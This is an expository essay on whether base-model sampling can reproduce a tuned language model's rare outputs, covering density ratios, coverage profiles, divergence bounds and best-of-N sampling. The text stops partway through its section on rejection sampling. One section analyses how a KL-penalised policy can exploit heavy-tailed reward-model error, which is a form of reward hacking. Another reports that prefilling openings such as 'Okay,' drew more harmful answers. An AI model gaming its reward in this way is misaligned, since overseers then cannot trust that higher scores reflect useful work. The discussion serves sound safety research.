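# Whether sampling from a base model can reach the tail behaviours of a tuned policy

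## Base models, tuned policies and the ways of reaching a rare output

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers usually build the model in two stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of documents. During post-training, or tuning, developers adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems.

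The two stages produce very different behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares continuations of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then drifts through governors, an executive order, a gambling statute and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned version of the same model, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. The base model could in principle have produced that short answer too. Because both models are probability distributions over the same set of texts, we can ask precisely how many attempts it would have needed.

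Below, π₀ stands for the base model and π for the tuned policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The base model is whatever model the tuning started from, even if that model had already been tuned. For example, *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) studies a reinforcement-learning run whose base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model.

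### The probability of a whole response

A model generates a response y to a prompt x one token at a time. The probability of the whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens so far:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_H|x, y₁, …, y_{H−1}),

where H is the number of tokens. Such products shrink fast. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 10⁻²³, although the model never took an unlikely step. The competition is also enormous. The number of possible sequences is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Almost any particular long text is therefore rare under any model, and a low probability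 alone says little about what tuning has done.

### How tuning moves the probabilities

Post-training mostly combines three methods, which differ in where the rewarded text comes from.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, with the same next-token objective as pretraining. People or other models can write the answers. Lambert describes about a million examples for Tülu 3, mostly synthetic, from models such as GPT-4o. Because the answers come from outside the base model, fine-tuning can raise the probability of responses that the base model would not produce in any realistic number of draws.

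Preference tuning uses comparisons between responses to train a model. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead, such as comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one. The model samples a group of responses, the check marks each as right or wrong, and the update raises the probability of the right ones. The mark usually covers the whole response, so it doesn't directly show which tokens made the response right or wrong. The method also depends on the model's own samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning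 Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) stresses that a problem with no correct sample offers no successful reasoning to reinforce. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training draws eight responses each time it visits the problem, each visit has about a 0.08% chance of producing a correct response to reinforce.

### The density ratio, and an example with three responses

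The density ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is how many times more likely a response is under the tuned policy than under the base model. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of ratio to define the coverage profile, the probability that a response drawn from the target distribution has a ratio of at least N.

Suppose one prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Base model π₀ | Tuned policy π | Density ratio |
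| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | about 0.56 |
| B | 0.0999 | 0.3 | about 3 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 2,000 |

Tuning has made A less common and B about three times as common, and it has raised C from 1 in 10,000 outputs to 1 in 5. C's ratio of 2,000 also compares waiting times, because C takes an average of 10,000 draws to appear from the base model and 5 from the tuned policy.

Where might such numbers come from? RLHF, and often RLVR, maximises the average reward minus a penalty: a constant β times the KL divergence, which is the average log density ratio over the tuned policy's own responses. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, restate the known optimum:

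π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing by π₀ leaves a density ratio that, for a given prompt, depends only on the reward. Two responses with equal rewards gain or lose by the same factor, however common or rare they were at the start. The tuned policy in the table is the optimum for β = 0.1 if A earns a reward of 0, B about 0.17 and C about 0.82. Less than one unit of reward is enough for a 2,000-fold increase, because the reward sits in an exponent.

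Actual training may not reach this optimum, because it learns from a limited number of samples and some recipes omit the penalty. Still, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves a result for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm. With right-or-wrong rewards, the probability of success under an idealised version of GRPO converges to a value above the starting model's.

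A response can be far more probable under the tuned policy than under the base model even when the base model gives every token in it a high probability. If the tuned policy gives each token of a 500-token response probability 0.92 and the base model gives each 0.90, the whole response is about 59,000 times as probable under the tuned policy. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines positions where the next-token predictions of a tuned model and its base differ strongly, and finds that RLVR rarely promotes tokens that were highly unlikely under the base. This finding about single tokens does not show that whole responses are likely under the base, since a response can be very rare even when none of its tokens is. *Rebellious Student* (2026) also reports a training method that moves tokens with a base probability below 1 in 1,000 into first place over ten times as often as the alternatives it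 tests, so the finding does not extend to every training method.

### Small probabilities and zero probabilities

The base model in the example gives C a small but nonzero probability, and real language models do the same for rare outputs. At each step, the model computes a score z_k for every token k in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, exp(z_k)/Σ_j exp(z_j). The exponential of any finite score is positive, so every token gets a positive probability. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities at each step, so it is also positive.

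Wu and colleagues observe that every finite completion the generation rules permit has positive probability, but many correct ones are so improbable that finite sampling will in effect never produce them. Almost every response has non-zero probability under both a base model and its tuned descendant, so a model's support, the set of responses with non-zero probability, is nearly useless for telling the two apart.

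The "almost" is needed because of the generation rules. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) recounts how the small probability that softmax leaves on every word led researchers to modify the distribution to reduce the effect of the tail. Common filters such as top-k and top-p sampling discard unlikely tokens before each draw, which makes any response that needs a discarded token impossible. The same string of characters can also split into tokens in several ways, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that softmax models give some probability to every split, including the non-standard ones. The probability of the text is the sum over all these splits. Common practice counts only the standard split, and the omitted probability is typically small.

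So the useful question is how many draws a success takes. If one draw succeeds with probability s, the probability of at least one success in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For response C, 1,000 draws from the base model give a chance of about 10%, 10,000 give 63%, and 30,000 give 95%. When s is far below 1/n, n draws will rarely include a success. Wu and colleagues therefore use empirical support, which counts only what a model produces at least once in a stated number of draws. In their case, it is the set of questions the model solves.

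### What it means to reach an output

"Reaching" a tuned policy's behaviour can mean producing the same text, producing some response with the same property, or reproducing the policy's whole distribution. These require such different amounts of sampling that an answer for one is often wrong for the others.

Trying to reproduce an exact text makes sense only when the text is short or highly predictable. Reproducing the 500-token response above would take around 10²³ draws from the base model and about 10¹⁸ from the tuned policy itself, which gives each token a probability of 0.92.

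Usually people care whether a response has some property, such as being correct, containing working code or failing in a particular way. The relevant probability is then the total probability of all responses with that property. If B and C are both correct, the base model answers correctly with probability 0.1 and needs ten draws on average, so C's ratio of 2,000 hardly matters. If only C is correct, the base model needs 10,000 draws on average. How far apart the two models look therefore depends on which responses count as correct.

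Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. Best-of-N sampling means drawing N responses, scoring each with a reward function, and keeping the one with the highest score. If the reward function is a perfect check of correctness, the success rate of best-of-N is exactly pass@N. Otherwise it can be lower, because a wrong response may score highest even when a correct one was sampled.

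Reproducing the whole distribution requires producing the right outputs in the right proportions, which best-of-N does not do in general. Suppose the reward function ranks C above B and B above A, and best-of-N takes 10,000 draws from the base model. It returns C about 63% of the time, B about 37%, and A practically never, whereas the tuned policy gives 20%, 30% and 50%. On a hard graph-colouring task, Wu and colleagues found that a base model answered 12% of questions correctly in one attempt, against 96% for its tuned version, but with 2,048 attempts per question both reached 100%. The base model can therefore produce correct answers on this task even though its distribution is far from the tuned model's.

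### Two kinds of tail

Response C is rare under the base model and common after tuning, so its density ratio is high. Anyone who samples the tuned policy a few times will see it. The only difficulty is finding it beforehand with the base model alone.

Other outputs are rare under both models. A response with probability one in a billion before and after tuning has a density ratio of 1, so comparing the two distributions would not single it out, and a sample of ordinary size from either model is very unlikely to contain it. Tuning can also make such outputs rarer. *F-GRPO* (2026) tracks a fixed set of correct solutions that were already rare under the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and finds that GRPO with eight samples per prompt makes them even less likely.

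This second kind of tail matters most when a model is widely used. If a model fails once in a million responses, a test with 10,000 draws misses the failure 99% of the time, but a service that answers 100 million queries a day produces about a hundred failures daily. Sampling from the base model instead doesn't help if π₀ is close to π, because the base model then fails about as rarely.

### Why the answer matters

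One reason to ask whether a base model can reach a tuned policy's rare outputs is to learn what tuning adds. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, in which post-training draws out abilities that the base model already has. In his example, changes to post-training alone raised the average score of the small open model OLMoE Instruct on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48. He expects the view to hold only for lighter post-training, though, as developers devote a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning.

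Seeing a behaviour after tuning is poor evidence that the base model lacked it. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised the probability of one effective opening, a paragraph break followed by "Okay", from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B. In Qwen3-14B, the probability of the opening "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58. These are roughly 5-fold and 15-fold increases, and a few dozen draws should be enough to produce either opening without tuning. When the Olmo base model was given the opening, its pass@1 on a set of maths problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the tuned version. Whether RLVR ever adds abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable remains in dispute.

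Sampling might also replace training. Best-of-N leaves the model's parameters unchanged but needs extra draws for every query. Power sampling draws whole responses with probability proportional to the base model's probability raised to a power above one. Tomihari and Sato cite earlier work in which it matched or beat models after reinforcement learning, with no further training and no external reward. It uses much more computation per answer than ordinary generation, so they train a model on its outputs. Whether sampling uses less computation than training depends on the number of draws. Ten base-model draws per query may well use less than a training run, but 10,000 per query will soon use more.

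Finally, a developer may want to foresee how a tuned model will fail before tuning or releasing it. Base models contain relevant behaviour. In a case study on safety, Wang and colleagues started the Olmo base model's responses with fixed words. Starting with "I'm sorry" made the model more likely to refuse both harmless and harmful requests, while "Okay," reduced refusals and produced more harmful answers to unsafe requests. Because the researchers supplied these openings, the result shows only how the model continues from them. To forecast failures, a developer would also need to know how likely the model is to produce the opening itself. The probability of a harmful answer by that route is the probability of the opening multiplied by the probability of a harmful answer given that opening, and tuning can change either one.

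## The coverage profile, a measure of how much of a policy lies far from its base

A density ratio describes a single response. To compare two whole models, we need to know how much of the tuned policy's output has a small ratio, so that a few draws from the base model might supply it, and how much has a large one. Chen and colleagues measure this with the coverage profile. In the notation used here,

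Cov_N(π‖π₀) = Pr[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ≥ N],

where x is a random prompt, y is a response that the tuned policy gives to it, and N is at least 1. If Cov_N is 0.05 at N = 1,000, then one in twenty of the tuned policy's responses is at least 1,000 times as likely under that policy as under the base model. Small values mean good coverage. Chen and colleagues mostly compare a pre-trained model with the distribution of its training data, but the definition works for any two distributions over responses.

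In the three-response example, B and C have ratios of about 3 and 2,000 and together make up half of the tuned policy's output, so the profile is 0.5 at N = 1. It drops to 0.2 just above N = 3, stays there up to N = 2,000, and is zero beyond that.

Every response with a ratio of at least N has a base probability of at most 1/N times its tuned probability. Summed over all such responses, the base model's probability of producing one is therefore at most Cov_N/N. If Cov_1000 = 0.05, the tuned policy produces such a response once in 20 draws, and the base model at most once in 20,000. A guarantee for best-of-N requires further argument, because a base model may succeed with other responses.

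### A tail probability and an average

Cov_N is the probability that the log density ratio is at least log N, so the profile gives the upper tail of that ratio's distribution as N varies. Chen and colleagues call the profile the cumulative distribution function, which is slightly loose because that function gives the probability of being at or below a value. KL divergence is the average of the log density ratio over the same responses.

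The two are easy to relate on a graph. If we plot Cov_N against log N, starting at N = 1, the KL divergence is the area under the curve minus a correction for responses that tuning made less likely. The correction never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37 nats. In the example the area is 1.85 and the correction 0.29, which leaves a KL divergence of 1.56 nats. Many different curves have the same area, so KL alone can't determine the profile. It does limit it, though:

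Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N), for N > 1.

The proof uses the function r log r − r + 1, where r is the density ratio, the tuned policy's probability for a response divided by the base model's. The average of this function over the base model's responses is the KL divergence, because r averages 1 there. Dividing the function by r gives log r − 1 + 1/r, which increases once r is above 1, so wherever r ≥ N, the function is at least r × (log N − 1 + 1/N). The function is never negative, so counting only the responses with r ≥ N can't raise the average. Over those responses, base probability times r sums to the tuned policy's total probability, which is Cov_N. The KL divergence is therefore at least Cov_N × (log N − 1 + 1/N). Chen and colleagues take the bound from a more general lemma by Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*.

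At N = 1,000, the bound for the example is 1.56/5.91, or about 0.26, and the true value is 0.20. At N = 10, the bound is about 1.11, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound only drops below 1 at around N = 12.

Chen and colleagues show that the upper bound cannot be improved much, using a pair of distributions with two outcomes. The tuned policy gives one outcome probability p, and the base model gives it p/N. Cov_N is then p, and for p up to one half it is at least KL/(log N − 1/2 + 1/(2N)), which differs from the upper bound only by about a half in the denominator. For small p, Cov_N nearly equals the upper bound. With p = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.0591 nats and the upper bound is 0.01001. The same pair shows that the simpler formula KL/log N is not a valid upper bound, since it would give 0.0086, less than the true 0.01.

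### Why the average misleads for long responses

The KL divergence between two models adds up over tokens. A difference of only 0.02 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 500 tokens, and the bound on Cov_1000 is then about 1.7. Lowering that bound to 0.1 would require an N of around 10⁴⁴. Chen and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of sampling. By the KL bound, coming within ε of the target's success rate takes roughly exp(KL/ε) draws, a number that grows exponentially with length.

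Whether this pessimism is justified depends on how the 10 nats are spread across responses. If every response has a log ratio near 10, then every ratio is about 22,000 and Cov_1000 is 1, so the pessimism is justified. If instead 95% of responses have ratios near 1 and the other 5% have log ratios near 200, the average is still about 10 nats, but Cov_1000 is only 0.05.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues resembles the second case. They trained small transformers to find paths through layered graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The KL divergence from the training distribution grew in proportion to the number of layers, but Cov_16 ended at about the same level each time. This happened because the correct path in 5% of the graphs followed a rule too hard for the model to learn. On these graphs, a model guessing evenly among the valid paths would be off by a factor of 16 with eight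 layers and 4,096 with 24. The KL divergence grows with the size of this error, while Cov_16 counts each failed graph once, however large the error.

A related bound limits the effect of a few responses on which the two models disagree wildly. For each response from the tuned policy, the KL divergence between the models' next-token distributions is summed over every position, and the total is capped at log N. Chen and colleagues prove that, for N above e, Cov_N is at most 2/(log N − 1) times the average capped total.

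Training that improves the average may worsen the tail, and vice versa. Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the example answers, which equals the KL divergence from the data distribution plus a constant. The model can keep lowering this loss by raising the probability of answers it already produces easily. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) left out the examples whose loss had fallen furthest since the start of training, so that later updates went to the rest. Compared with standard fine-tuning, this lowered OLMo-3 7B's pass@1 on the programming benchmark MBPP+ from 53.0% to 51.4%, but raised its pass@16 from 74.7% to 78.8%. On the maths benchmark OMEGA-500, pass@16 was essentially unchanged.

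Malladi and colleagues report pass@16 because they cannot compute the coverage profile, which requires the probabilities of the unknown process that produced the example answers. For a tuned policy and its base, the probabilities under both may be available. Pass@k is a reasonable substitute for preparing a model for reinforcement learning, which is their purpose, because a reward can only reinforce successes that the model samples. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the base model's initial probability of a behaviour strongly affected whether sparse rewards could teach it.

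### A small mass at a very large ratio

Suppose that one in every thousand responses from a tuned policy is of a kind that the base model produces once in a billion, and that the two models otherwise agree. The probability ratio for these responses is one million, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats. Changing an even choice between two phrasings into a 58–42 split produces roughly the same divergence, and hardly anyone would notice that change.

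The bound from the previous pages is nearly exact here. At N = 1,000,000, a KL divergence of 0.013 allows a mass of at most 0.001, which is the mass this policy has. KL therefore limits how much output can lie at a given ratio, but the limit tightens only with the logarithm of the ratio, so a change that matters a great deal can produce a very small KL divergence.

This matters for RLHF, which commonly uses a KL penalty to limit how much a policy can exploit errors in the learned reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write that reward as the sum of a response's true usefulness and an error. They prove that a policy close to the base model can still exploit the error substantially if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, meaning that its chance of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

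The construction takes all responses with a reward above t and scales up their combined probability to c/t. Each of these responses has a reward above t, so for large t the average reward rises by at least about c. The KL divergence from the base model is at most about c/t times log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the base model's probability of producing a reward above t. If the reward has a heavy tail under the base model, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases, while the gain in average reward remains.

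For instance, if the base model's reward exceeds t with probability P(t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, its average reward is 1.5. Responses with rewards above 10,000 then have a base probability of 10⁻¹². Raising their share to one in a thousand adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.02 nats. Raising the share of responses with rewards above one million to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If P(t) instead fell like e⁻ᵗ, the divergence needed to add c to the average reward would approach c nats as the threshold rose, so a higher threshold would not bring it close to zero.

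If the extreme rewards come from error, and true usefulness has a light tail, the policy gains almost no usefulness. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum is also undefined for a heavy-tailed reward, because its normalising constant Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses, is infinite. The penalised objective can then rise without limit, so no best policy exists.

The coverage profile of the policy at the first threshold shows a mass of 0.001 at a ratio of a billion. The profile gives the size of this group of outputs and its distance from the base separately, while KL combines them into one number. Even when Cov_N is small, the group can dominate the average reward if rewards are unbounded and its outputs score high enough. The best-of-N guarantees of Chen and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1.

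The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary penalised training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They also prove that if error and usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the optimal policy's usefulness grow without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, however, and they say it seems to fail in practice.

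The paper's experiments gave little sign of heavy-tailed rewards. Rewards from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, looked approximately normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, though results on random tokens were ambiguous. Sampling is a poor way to study an extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Getting a high reward with little divergence, as in the theorem, would require far higher rewards or far likelier text. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both reward models in the study were small. The problem can't take this form with the right-or-wrong rewards of RLVR, because a bounded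 reward has no heavy tail.

### Going through an intermediate model

Developers often tune a model in stages, for example with supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning second. If we know how far each stage moved the model, what can we conclude about the whole journey? Write π₁ for the model after the first stage. A chain rule proved by Chen and colleagues gives

Cov_{KM}(π‖π₀) ≤ M × Cov_K(π₁‖π₀) + Cov_M(π‖π₁),

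for K and M of at least 1. The argument is that a response with an overall ratio of at least KM must have gained a factor of at least M in the second stage or at least K in the first. The last term covers the first possibility. In the remaining cases the second stage multiplied the probability by less than M, so their total probability under π is at most M times what it was under π₁.

That factor of M is easy to overlook. Suppose response C has probability 0.0001 in the base model, 0.01 after fine-tuning and 0.2 after reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuned model gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.79 and 0.20. After fine-tuning, only 1% of the output has a large ratio to the base. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the probability of C by 20 and that of no other response by more than 1.5. With M = 21 and K = 95, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.21 on the share of final output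 with an overall ratio of 1,995 or more, and the true share is 0.20. After two fairly mild stages, a fifth of the output consists of a response that was very rare under the original base. Adding the two tail masses without the factor would have given only 0.01.

Chen and colleagues use the rule to relate a pre-trained model's coverage of its training data to its coverage of a task. If a tenth of the data distribution's responses are correct, a policy that produces only those responses gives each one 10 times its probability under the data distribution, so any gap in the model's coverage of the data can grow tenfold on the task.

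### Other measures of distance

Several older statistics also compare two distributions using the density ratio r. They differ mainly in how heavily they weight large ratios. The table gives their values for the three-response example and for the policy with a mass of 0.001 at a ratio of one million.

| Statistic | Definition | Three responses | Small mass, large ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
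| Squared Hellinger distance | half the sum of (√π − √π₀)² | 0.15 | 0.0005 |
| KL divergence | average of log r under π | 1.56 | 0.013 |
| χ² divergence | average of r under π, minus 1 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Maximum ratio | largest r | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cov_1000 | probability under π that r ≥ 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| E_1000 | sum of (π − 1,000π₀) where positive | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The Hellinger distance never exceeds 1, and very large ratios barely affect it. It gives the bound Cov_N ≤ 2N/(√N − 1)² times the squared distance, because wherever r ≥ N, √π exceeds √π₀ by at least (1 − 1/√N) times √π. For the three responses, the bound is 0.65 at N = 10, where the KL bound was useless, and 0.32 at N = 1,000, where the KL bound was better. The Hellinger bound never drops below twice the squared distance, however large N becomes, so it doesn't help far out in the tail.

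The χ² divergence gives a tighter bound than KL when N is large. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, gives Cov_N ≤ (1 + χ²)/N. In the example, this bound is loose at N = 1,000, where it is 0.40, but almost exact at N = 2,000. At N = 100,000 it is 0.004, compared with 0.15 from KL. However, a single rare response can dominate χ². A mass of one in a million at a ratio of 10¹² adds a million to χ², even though a user would almost never see the response.

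Rényi divergences lie between these extremes. The Rényi divergence of order λ, for λ above 1, is the logarithm of the average of r^(λ−1) under π, divided by λ − 1. It approaches KL as λ falls to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at λ = 2, and approaches the log of the maximum ratio as λ grows. This gives the bound Cov_N ≤ (exp(D_λ)/N)^(λ−1), so a higher order gives faster decay in N unless the divergence is already very large. It may often be very large for long texts, because the maximum ratio can grow exponentially with length.

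Block and Polyanskiy compare such measures by asking how many base draws are enough to pick one whose distribution is within ε of the target. They measure closeness by total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of draws is exp(KL/ε) given only the KL divergence, χ²/ε given χ², and the maximum ratio given that ratio. For the three responses and ε = 0.1, these come to about 6 million, 4,000 and 2,000. The distributions are the same in each case, but the first number is much larger because that many draws must be enough for any pair with a KL divergence of 1.56. If only the total variation or Hellinger distance is known, no number of draws is guaranteed to be enough, because those measures stay finite even when the base model gives zero probability to part of the target.

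The E_γ divergence is the measure closest to the coverage profile. It is also called the hockey-stick divergence because of the shape of max(r − γ, 0), the function it averages over the base model's responses. Cov_N is the tuned policy's total mass at ratios of N or more, and E_N is that mass minus N times the base model's mass on the same responses. In the example, C contributes 0.2 to Cov_1000 but only 0.2 − 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 to E_1000. The two profiles carry nearly the same information, since Cov_2N/2 ≤ E_N ≤ Cov_N.

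E_γ also limits how closely sampling from the base model can match the target. A rule that picks one of n base draws can make no response more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. Block and Polyanskiy show that the result must then differ from the target by at least E_n in total variation. With 1,000 draws in the example, that distance is at least 0.1 for any selection rule. The coverage profile is easier to read and to estimate, because it is just the share of the tuned policy's responses that pass a threshold.

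### Counting answers instead of texts

All of these measures, as used so far, treat two responses as different even if they differ by only one word. This can make a base model look much worse than it is. Suppose a base model answers a problem correctly half the time, with that probability spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and tuning makes it always answer with just one of those wordings. The probability of that wording rises from 0.0005 to 1, a ratio of 2,000, so Cov_1000 is 1, the worst possible value. Yet the base model needs only two draws on average to answer correctly.

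Chen and colleagues suggest an alternative for reasoning tasks. Split each response into a reasoning trace and a final answer, and use the ratio of the answers' probabilities:

Cov^ans_N = Pr[π(answer|x)/π₀(answer|x) ≥ N].

The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all traces that lead to it. In the wording example, the answer's ratio is 2, so answer-level coverage is zero at every N above 2. Answer-level coverage is the right measure when only the final answer matters, but a user who needs a valid proof can't rely on it, since a base model may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

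Chen and colleagues state that the answer-level profile is never larger than the sequence-level one. This is usually roughly true, but it can fail at a particular N. Suppose a tuned policy always gives the same answer, using two traces with probability 0.5 each, and the base model gives those traces probabilities 0.06 and 0.03. The ratios of tuned to base probability are about 8 and 17, so only the second trace is above the threshold of 10, and the sequence-level Cov_10 is 0.5. The answer as a whole has a ratio of 1/0.09, or about 11, so both traces count and the answer-level Cov_10 is 1.

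A slightly weaker inequality does hold, namely that Cov^ans_N is at most 2 × Cov_{N/2}. If an answer's ratio is at least N, traces with ratios below N/2 can account for at most half of its probability under the tuned policy, so at least half must come from traces with ratios of N/2 or above. Good coverage of whole texts therefore implies good coverage of answers, with a factor of two lost in both the threshold and the bound. The wording example shows that the reverse implication fails completely.

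The answer-level measure is harder to compute. Computing a model's probability for one text takes a single pass through the network, but its probability for an answer is a sum over too many traces to enumerate, so researchers have to estimate it by sampling. Open-ended writing may have no final answer to isolate. Chen and colleagues leave to future work such "semantic" notions of coverage, which would go beyond exact probabilities to account for what a model has learned to represent.

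## How many base-model draws each task needs

The number of base-model draws needed depends on the task. The task may be to find a single example of a behaviour, get answers that score as well as the tuned policy's, produce outputs in the tuned policy's proportions, or estimate its averages accurately. Each task sets a stricter requirement for the sample than the one before, but doesn't always need more draws. Response C from the running example, which has probability 0.0001 under the base model and 0.2 under the tuned policy, illustrates the differences.

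### Producing a behaviour once

Let S be a set of responses that share some property, such as containing a particular error, and let π(S) and π₀(S) be the probabilities that the two models produce a member of S. The base model needs 1/π₀(S) draws on average to produce its first one. A 95% chance of at least one takes about 3/π₀(S) draws. The tuned policy plays no part in this count. Coverage becomes useful when we know π(S) but not π₀(S), because for any M of at least 1

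π(S) ≤ M × π₀(S) + Cov_M.

This follows from splitting S at a density ratio of M. Each response in S with a ratio below M has a tuned probability of less than M times its base probability, so together these responses contribute at most M × π₀(S). The rest of S contributes at most Cov_M, the tuned policy's probability of producing any response with a ratio of M or more, inside S or outside it. Chen and colleagues split the responses in the same way to prove their chain rule.

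Rearranging gives π₀(S) ≥ (π(S) − Cov_M)/M. Suppose a tuned policy shows some behaviour in 10% of its responses and Cov_100 is 0.02. The base model must show it with probability at least 0.08/100, or 0.0008, so it takes at most 1,250 draws on average to see the behaviour once. The inequality holds for every M, so we can try several values and keep the largest lower bound.

If π(S) is no larger than Cov_M, the lower bound on π₀(S) is zero or negative, and so uninformative. All of S may consist of high-ratio responses, whose base probability can be arbitrarily small. With Cov_100 at 0.02, the base model might in practice never show a behaviour that appears in 1% of the tuned policy's responses, even though 98% of the tuned policy's output is well covered. A larger M helps only if Cov_M is below π(S) at that M. For C, Cov_M equals 0.2 up to M = 2,000, so the bound is zero. Just above 2,000,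 Cov_M is zero and the bound is almost exactly the true value of 0.0001. For a failure that occurs once in a million responses, the bound is positive only if Cov_M is below one in a million.

These probabilities are averages over prompts, so 1/π₀(S) is the right count when every draw uses a new random prompt. Suppose the base model shows a behaviour in 2% of its responses to half the prompts and in none of its responses to the other half. Drawing a new prompt each time produces the behaviour after 100 draws on average, but resampling a single prompt from the second half never does. The inequality also holds for a single prompt, using that prompt's own probabilities and coverage profile.

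### Matching the tuned policy's reward

Best-of-N replaces the search for a particular behaviour with a search for a high score. Assume for now that the reward function measures exactly what we want, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues prove that if Cov_M is at most 1/2, then best-of-N with

N ≥ 2M × log(1/ε)

draws has an average reward at most Cov_M + ε below the tuned policy's. With Cov_1000 = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, about 9,200 draws are enough to keep the shortfall to 0.06. If the tuned policy solves 80% of a set of problems, best-of-9,200 from the base model then solves at least 74%.

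Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove the lemma behind this result in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* by comparing best-of-N with an imaginary procedure. The procedure accepts each of the N draws with probability equal to its density ratio divided by M, or with certainty if the ratio is above M. Accepted responses follow the tuned policy's distribution, except that the procedure caps each response's probability at M times its base probability and rescales what remains. The cap removes at most Cov_M of the tuned policy's probability, and so at most Cov_M of its reward. When Cov_M is at most 1/2, each draw has at least a 1/(2M) chance of acceptance, so the chance of accepting nothing in 2M × log(1/ε) draws is at most ε. Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring draw, so it does at least as well as this procedure on the same draws.

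In the opposite direction, Chen and colleagues prove that for any N of at least 2, there is a right-or-wrong reward for which best-of-N falls short of the tuned policy by at least half of Cov_2N. The reward in the proof is 1 for responses whose ratio is at least 2N and 0 for all others. The tuned policy's average reward is Cov_2N. The base model produces a rewarded response with probability at most Cov_2N/(2N) per draw, so the probability that N draws include one is at most half of Cov_2N. In the example with N = 1,000, only C has a reward of 1. The tuned policy averages 0.2 and best-of-1,000 averages 0.095, so the shortfall is 0.105, just above the theorem's minimum of 0.1.

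This lower bound concerns the worst possible reward, but most real rewards also give credit for responses the base model can produce. Suppose a checker accepts both B and C. Ten base draws then succeed 65% of the time, compared with 50% for one response from the tuned policy, even though Cov_20 is still 0.2. When Chen and colleagues call good coverage necessary for best-of-N, they mean necessary for a guarantee that holds for every reward, so a large Cov_N doesn't show that sampling from the base model will fail on a particular task.

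Coverage tracked performance in the path-finding experiments. The KL divergence from the training distribution fell steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did.

Matching the tuned policy is also an easier standard than succeeding reliably. If only C counts as a success, about 2,231 base draws give a 20% chance of including it, which equals the tuned policy's rate, while a 95% chance takes about 30,000. The first number is much smaller because the tuned policy produces C only one time in five. If a tuned policy succeeded 95% of the time, using only responses with a ratio of 2,000, matching it would take about 6,300 draws.

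### Imitating the whole distribution

Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann introduced in 1951, can reproduce how often the tuned policy gives each response, as well as its successes. It accepts each base draw with probability equal to the draw's density ratio divided by the largest such ratio for any response, and returns the first draw it accepts.

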